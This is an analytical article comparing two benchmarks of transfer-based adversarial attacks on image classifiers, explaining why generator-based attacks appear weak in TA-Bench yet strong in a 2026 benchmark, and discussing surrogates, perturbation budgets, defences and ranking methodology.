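A benchmark removes many of the differences that make results from separate papers hard to compare, because one team runs every attack on the same images, against the same victim models and under the same perturbation budget. Two large benchmarks of transfer attacks include trained generators, and their results appear to conflict. In TA-Bench, from 2023, a well-tuned iterative attack easily beat every generator. In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the best generator beat all but five of the roughly 100 other untargeted attacks.

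### Generators against a tuned rival

Li and colleagues built TA-Bench around 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. All ten victim models classified the original photographs correctly, so an attack's success rate is 100% minus the victims' accuracy on the perturbed versions. The team downloaded generators that the original researchers had released, all trained with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. ResNet-152 isn't one of the ten victims, so the generators' averages contain no white-box results.

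The competing iterative attack combines several earlier techniques. At each of its 100 steps, it adds random noise to the image, removes the perturbation from a random half of the patches, resizes the image and shifts it by up to three pixels. It then computes the surrogate's gradient on the result, adds momentum from earlier steps and moves each pixel by 1/255. Because the image changes at every step, the attack can't rely on details that matter only in one exact version. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the other nine victim models had an average accuracy of 87.8% under plain I-FGSM, 82.4% when only momentum was added (MI-FGSM) and 35.7% under the full combination.

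The table gives the victim networks' average accuracy after each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The older networks are ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3. The newer ones are two recent convolutional networks, four vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention.

| Attack | Three older networks | Seven newer networks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
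| Tuned iterative attack | 6.8% | 41.6% | 31.14% |
| GAPF | 9.3% | 71.6% | 52.91% |
| BIA | 26.3% | 86.2% | 68.24% |
| CDA | 41.3% | 82.2% | 69.96% |
| TTP | 45.1% | 92.0% | 77.92% |
| C-GSP | 55.6% | 90.8% | 80.21% |

GAPF trains its generator to push the surrogate's internal features for the altered image as far as possible from those for the original. It nearly matches the tuned attack on the older networks and slightly beats it on VGG-19. Almost all of its 22-point deficit comes from the newer networks. If Li and colleagues had tested only ResNet, VGG and Inception models, as many earlier papers did, the two attacks would have looked about equally good.

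The other generators had disadvantages that the averages don't show. TTP and C-GSP are targeted attacks, but TA-Bench counts any wrong answer as a success, so their low rank is little evidence of how well they produce a chosen wrong answer. BIA, from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, was designed to fool classifiers for datasets other than ImageNet. The papers behind CDA and BIA also reported most of their results at a perturbation budget of 10/255. If the released generators were trained with that larger budget, limiting their output to 8/255 may have weakened them.

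The tuned attack had an advantage too, because Li and colleagues chose it from many combinations based on its results against these same ten victims. When they ran it from a ResNet-50 against 15 further models, average accuracy under attack was 52.4%, compared with 35.7% for the original ten. Some of the extra models are very large and may be harder to fool. Li and colleagues didn't test the generators on these models, so the gap there is unknown. But GAPF would have to lose far less effectiveness than the tuned attack did to erase the tuned attack's 22-point lead.

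### The leading generators in 2026 are old ones

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on eight ordinary classifiers and five defences, using 1,000 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows the average success rate for each group of target models. The last three rows are iterative attacks.

| Attack | Four convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
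| LTP (2021) | 99.2% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.07% |
| CDTP (2019) | 97.7% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.64% |
| dSVA (2025) | 84.5% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 58.52% |
| GE-AdvGAN (2024) | 82.1% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.24% |
| DiffAttack (2024) | 60.5% | 41.7% | 43.6% | 48.19% |
| ADA (2022) | 79.4% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 44.05% |
| FAP (2024) | 66.3% | 26.9% | 36.8% | 42.85% |
| MI-FGSM | 62.2% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| GRA | 86.9% | 63.0% | 56.6% | 67.9% |
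| OPS | 99.0% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |

LTP and GAPF are two names for the same attack, as are CDTP and CDA. The same attack therefore ranks first among the generator-based attacks in both benchmarks, and the two oldest generator-based attacks in the 2026 benchmark beat all the newer ones. Neither of these two trains a discriminator to tell real images from altered ones. GE-AdvGAN, which trains one as AdvGAN did, ranks fourth of seven.

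It is less clear which surrogate each generator in the 2026 benchmark used. The default is a ResNet-50, but the tables for generators, unlike those for most other classes of attack, don't name the surrogate. An attack usually does best on its own surrogate, so the scores offer some clues. DiffAttack succeeds 92.3% of the time on the ResNet-50 and about half the time on the other convolutional networks. FAP also does much better on the ResNet-50, so both probably used it. dSVA did not, because its generator learns from two vision transformers. LTP and CDTP succeed at least 95% of the time on all four convolutional networks, so they could have used any of several surrogates.

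GE-AdvGAN and ADA do about 20 points worse on the ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. This suggests that they were trained against a different surrogate, but doesn't prove it, because in GE-AdvGAN's own paper a generator trained against a ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 slightly more often than the ResNet-152 itself. Some of the ranking among generators may therefore come from their surrogates rather than their methods.

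### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

LTP's average success rate is 47% in TA-Bench and 75% in the 2026 benchmark. Most of the difference is on transformers, where its rate rises from 14% to 54% on ViT and from 20% to 94% on Swin, although the two teams may not have used the same versions of these models. On older networks, LTP's success rate was already high in TA-Bench, so it rises less, for example from 85% to 99% on Inception-v3.

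The larger budget could explain much of that rise. Li and colleagues repeated their tests of iterative attacks at 16/255. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rate of NAA, an attack on the surrogate's internal features, rose from 30% to 70%. The tuned attack rose less, from 64% to 85%, since it had less room to improve. Li and colleagues tested no generator at the larger budget, and Wang and colleagues tested none at the smaller one, so it is an inference that a generator gains as much from the extra budget as NAA does.

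The strength of the iterative attacks used for comparison also varies between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark ran untargeted attacks for ten steps, while TA-Bench allowed 100 and chose NAA's layer separately for each surrogate. With a perturbation limit of 16/255 and a ResNet-50 surrogate, NAA fooled the other ordinary classifiers about 40% of the time in the 2026 benchmark and 70% in TA-Bench. TA-Bench uses newer victim models and counts only images they classified correctly before the attack, both of which should lower its rate. This suggests that the 2026 settings understate what some iterative attacks can do.

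MI-FGSM appears in both benchmarks, so it can serve as a common reference. Leaving out ResNet-50, which was MI-FGSM's surrogate, the remaining nine TA-Bench victims kept these average accuracies:

| Attack | Average accuracy on the nine victims |
|---|---|
| GAPF / LTP | 58.0% |
| BIA | 72.4% |
| CDA / CDTP | 73.8% |
| TTP | 81.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 82.4% |
| C-GSP | 83.3% |

The generators used a ResNet-152 as their surrogate, but that probably makes little difference. The tuned attack reduced the accuracy of these nine victim models to 35.7% with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 34.3% with a ResNet-152.

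So the untargeted generators beat MI-FGSM in TA-Bench too. The best generator leads MI-FGSM by 24 points in TA-Bench and 37 in the 2026 benchmark, but trails the best iterative attack by 22 and 16 points. The results look contradictory mainly because TA-Bench lists its generators next to a very strong attack, while a reader of the 2026 benchmark may compare LTP's 75.07% with MI-FGSM's 38.3%.

Two other differences affect the averages but don't explain why generators look strong in 2026. The 2026 averages include the ResNet-50, on which MI-FGSM succeeds 99.9% of the time. Without that model, MI-FGSM's average falls from 38.3% to 33.1% and LTP's from 75.1% to 73.0%, so LTP's lead grows. The benchmark also doesn't appear to filter out ordinary errors, which narrow the gap between weak and strong attacks.

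*Shared Vulnerabilities* (July 2026) provides a partial check, since it tested attacks only on images that every model first classified correctly. There too, FAP beat a basic iterative attack but fell far behind OPS. However, FAP came last among the seven attacks in its class in the February benchmark, so its result doesn't show how LTP would do under the stricter count.

### What the averages hide

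GE-AdvGAN succeeds 90.1% of the time on VGG-16 and 90.3% on MobileNet-v2, but only 12.1% on PiT, a transformer, so its average of 52.24% is far from its success rate on any of these models. MI-FGSM has a much lower average but does better on PiT, at 22.5%.

A generator may do badly on an unfamiliar architecture because of how it was trained. *AIM* (2025), which proposes a targeted generator, points out that a generator's perturbations may overfit to the surrogate or dataset used in training. An iterative attack can also overfit, but it can counter this while it works on each image, for example with random resizing, whereas a generator has to learn to avoid overfitting during training.

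GE-AdvGAN tries to do this. AdvGAN updates its generator with the gradient of the attack loss at the altered image x + G(x). Zhu and colleagues replace that gradient with

g = −sign( average over i of ∇L(xᵢ, y) )

where L is the surrogate's loss, y is the correct label and each xᵢ is a randomly changed copy of the altered image. To make a copy, they add noise and use a mathematical transform to split the image into wave patterns, from coarse shapes to fine detail. They multiply each pattern by a random number close to 1 and rebuild the image. The generator therefore learns from ten slightly different images at each step and not from one. The minus sign is there because training lowers the generator's loss, whereas the attack has to raise the surrogate's.

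An earlier iterative attack, SSM, uses nearly the same transformation, so the 2026 benchmark offers an unusually close comparison between a generator and an iterative attack:

| Victims | GE-AdvGAN | SSM |
|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks | 82.1% | 89.1% |
| Four transformers | 23.8% | 67.8% |
| Five defences | 51.2% | 53.1% |
| All 13 | 52.24% | 68.7% |

GE-AdvGAN and SSM are almost level on the defences and fairly close on convolutional networks, but SSM is 44 points ahead on transformers. The comparison isn't perfect, because GE-AdvGAN may have had a different surrogate and also trains under AdvGAN's other loss terms. Still, the results suggest that randomised copies help a generator less than an iterative attack when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's. Not all generators do poorly on transformers, since LTP scores 78.9% on them.

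Each attack's success rate also varies between defences, which the averages don't show. Against DiffPure, a purifier based on a diffusion model, dSVA and GE-AdvGAN succeed 46.9% and 45.3% of the time, while LTP, the overall leader, succeeds only 26.0% of the time. Against NRP, another purifier, LTP reaches 69.8% but dSVA only 15.3%, well below even I-FGSM's 42.3%.

DiffAttack alters a picture inside a diffusion model and aims for changes that people won't notice. Wang and colleagues attribute its low average success rate to that aim, but their benchmark doesn't measure image quality. In tests by Shaar and colleagues, DiffAttack's images were by far the hardest to spot among those from four attacks. However, their average PSNR was below the 24.05 decibels that a cap of 16/255 guarantees, so DiffAttack exceeded that cap on at least some images. If it also did so in the 2026 benchmark, it achieved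 its 48.19% success rate with a larger budget than the other attacks had.

### GE-AdvGAN in its own paper

Zhu and colleagues also used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255, and they report average success rates between 76% and 81%, depending on the surrogate. The 2026 benchmark's average is 52.24%. The difference comes mostly from the choice of victim models, not from a failure to reproduce the result.

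The GE-AdvGAN paper tests its attack on seven convolutional networks, three of them Inception models with an early form of adversarial training, and on no transformers. On the benchmark's convolutional networks, GE-AdvGAN averages 82.1%, in line with its own paper. On Inception-v3, the one model that clearly appears in both, it scores 79.8% in the benchmark and 85% in the paper, which used a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The rest of the difference between the benchmark and the paper comes from the benchmark's transformers and stronger defences. GE-AdvGAN fooled the paper's adversarially trained networks between 57% and 82% of the time, but it scores 41.2% against the benchmark's adversarially trained model, about the same as attacks that do almost nothing.

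The choice of victims also decides whether GE-AdvGAN beats NAA, the strongest iterative rival in its paper. With a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the results were:

| Victims | NAA | GE-AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary Inception networks | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| Three adversarially trained ones | 54.4% | 73.8% |

GE-AdvGAN's lead in this test comes entirely from the defended networks. In the 2026 benchmark, it again beats NAA on average (52.24% to 40.5%), but NAA does better on PiT, at 29.6%.

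Some of the paper's other comparisons are doubtful. MI-FGSM, which the paper calls MIM, fools its own ResNet-152 surrogate only 25.1% of the time, but fools Inception-v3, which it had no access to, 52.9% of the time. With full access to the surrogate, it should almost always succeed, as it does in the 2026 benchmark. FDA, another competing attack, reaches only 26.2% on the same surrogate. The cause may be a mismatch between two versions of ResNet-152 or an error in the table. Either way, these rows probably inflate GE-AdvGAN's claimed average lead of 34 points over its competitors.

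Zhu and colleagues also cite AdvGAN's success rate in the MNIST challenge as 92.76%, when it was really 7.24%. This mistake doesn't affect their own experiments.

The paper's measurements of how much each attack changes the image are more useful. With a cap of 16/255, GE-AdvGAN changes pixel values by about 14/255 on average and AdvGAN by about 15/255, so both change almost every pixel by nearly the maximum allowed. The paper gives no such figures for the iterative attacks. If those make smaller changes on average, a shared cap gives the generators an advantage, because larger overall changes tend to transfer better. Neither benchmark reports average change sizes.

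### Targeted attacks

The 2026 benchmark includes three targeted generators. TTP trains its generator so that the surrogate responds to an altered image as it does to real pictures of the target class. M3D trains against two surrogate classifiers and tries to reduce their disagreement, so that the attack depends less on either one. AIM gives the generator an extra image of the target class. The table compares these generators with three iterative attacks, which ran for 300 steps per image.

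| Attack | Seven ordinary models, without ResNet-50 | HGD | Other four defences | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3D | 61.9% | 80.2% | 1.5% | 46.8% |
| TTP | 36.6% | 57.8% | 1.0% | 29.9% |
| AIM | 28.7% | 30.3% | 0.4% | 23.2% |
| L2T | 77.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 56.6% |
| Everywhere | 54.0% | 56.3% | 0.6% | 41.3% |
| OPS | 23.7% | 70.0% | 42.4% | 37.7% |

M3D has the second-highest average of all the targeted attacks, behind L2T, so generators hold up about as well here as in the untargeted tests. All three fail almost completely against four of the five defences. The exception is HGD, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification. Because of HGD, M3D averages 17% over all five defences, which would make it look moderately effective against defences in general.

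The OPS row is probably wrong. OPS is the weakest of the six attacks on ordinary models, yet the only one with notable success against the four harder defences. Its 45.2% against the adversarially trained model is about what untargeted attacks score there, largely through errors the model makes without any attack. The defence tests may have mistakenly counted any wrong answer as a success, instead of only the target class. The row also doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' conclusion that all the attacks in this group have limited effect on defences. If the four rates are really near zero, OPS's average falls from 37.7% to about 25%.

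The test set gives each image its own target label, and some generators need retraining for every new target. The benchmark also doesn't report how many generators it used or which targets they covered.

### Ranking across categories

The tables above compare attacks across categories. Wang and colleagues advise comparing them within a category instead, because attacks from different categories can be combined. For example, OPS changes how an attack computes its gradient, while another attack may change the loss. Ranking one above the other could lead a researcher to discard an idea that would have improved the higher-ranked attack.

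The warning is sound for researchers who want to know which idea is best. It applies less to generators, because Li and colleagues found that they couldn't add their tuned combination directly to one. GE-AdvGAN shows that some of the same techniques can be used during training, but that requires building a new generator, and nobody can predict its results from the existing tables.

A company that has time to test its image classifier with only one attack has to compare attacks across categories. The 2026 benchmark used the same images, victim models and nominal budget for every attack, so its results are reasonable evidence of which finished implementation will cause the most errors. For this choice, the company doesn't need to know whether the generator, the surrogate or the tuning explains an attack's success.

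It should weight the victims to match its own situation, however. If w is the chance that the classifier is a transformer, then

expected success = w · (success on transformers) + (1 − w) · (success on convolutional networks)

Excluding the ResNet-50, GE-AdvGAN has an average success rate of 86.7% on convolutional networks, compared with 49.9% for DiffAttack. If the probability that the target is a transformer (w) is 0.2, the expected success rate is 74% for GE-AdvGAN and 48% for DiffAttack. If w is 0.8, it is 36% for GE-AdvGAN and 43% for DiffAttack. DiffAttack would therefore be the better choice for a company that probably uses a transformer, even though GE-AdvGAN has the higher overall average in the benchmark.

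On success rate alone, OPS is the obvious choice for an untargeted test, since it beats every generator on transformers and defences and matches LTP on convolutional networks. LTP's advantage is speed, because OPS computes gradients over many transformed copies of each image. The benchmark gives no running times, although Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report them. OPS would probably be practical for a company with a thousand test images. If the company had to alter images as they arrived, or had millions of them, it might reasonably accept LTP's lower success rate in exchange for speed, provided that someone had already trained a suitable generator.
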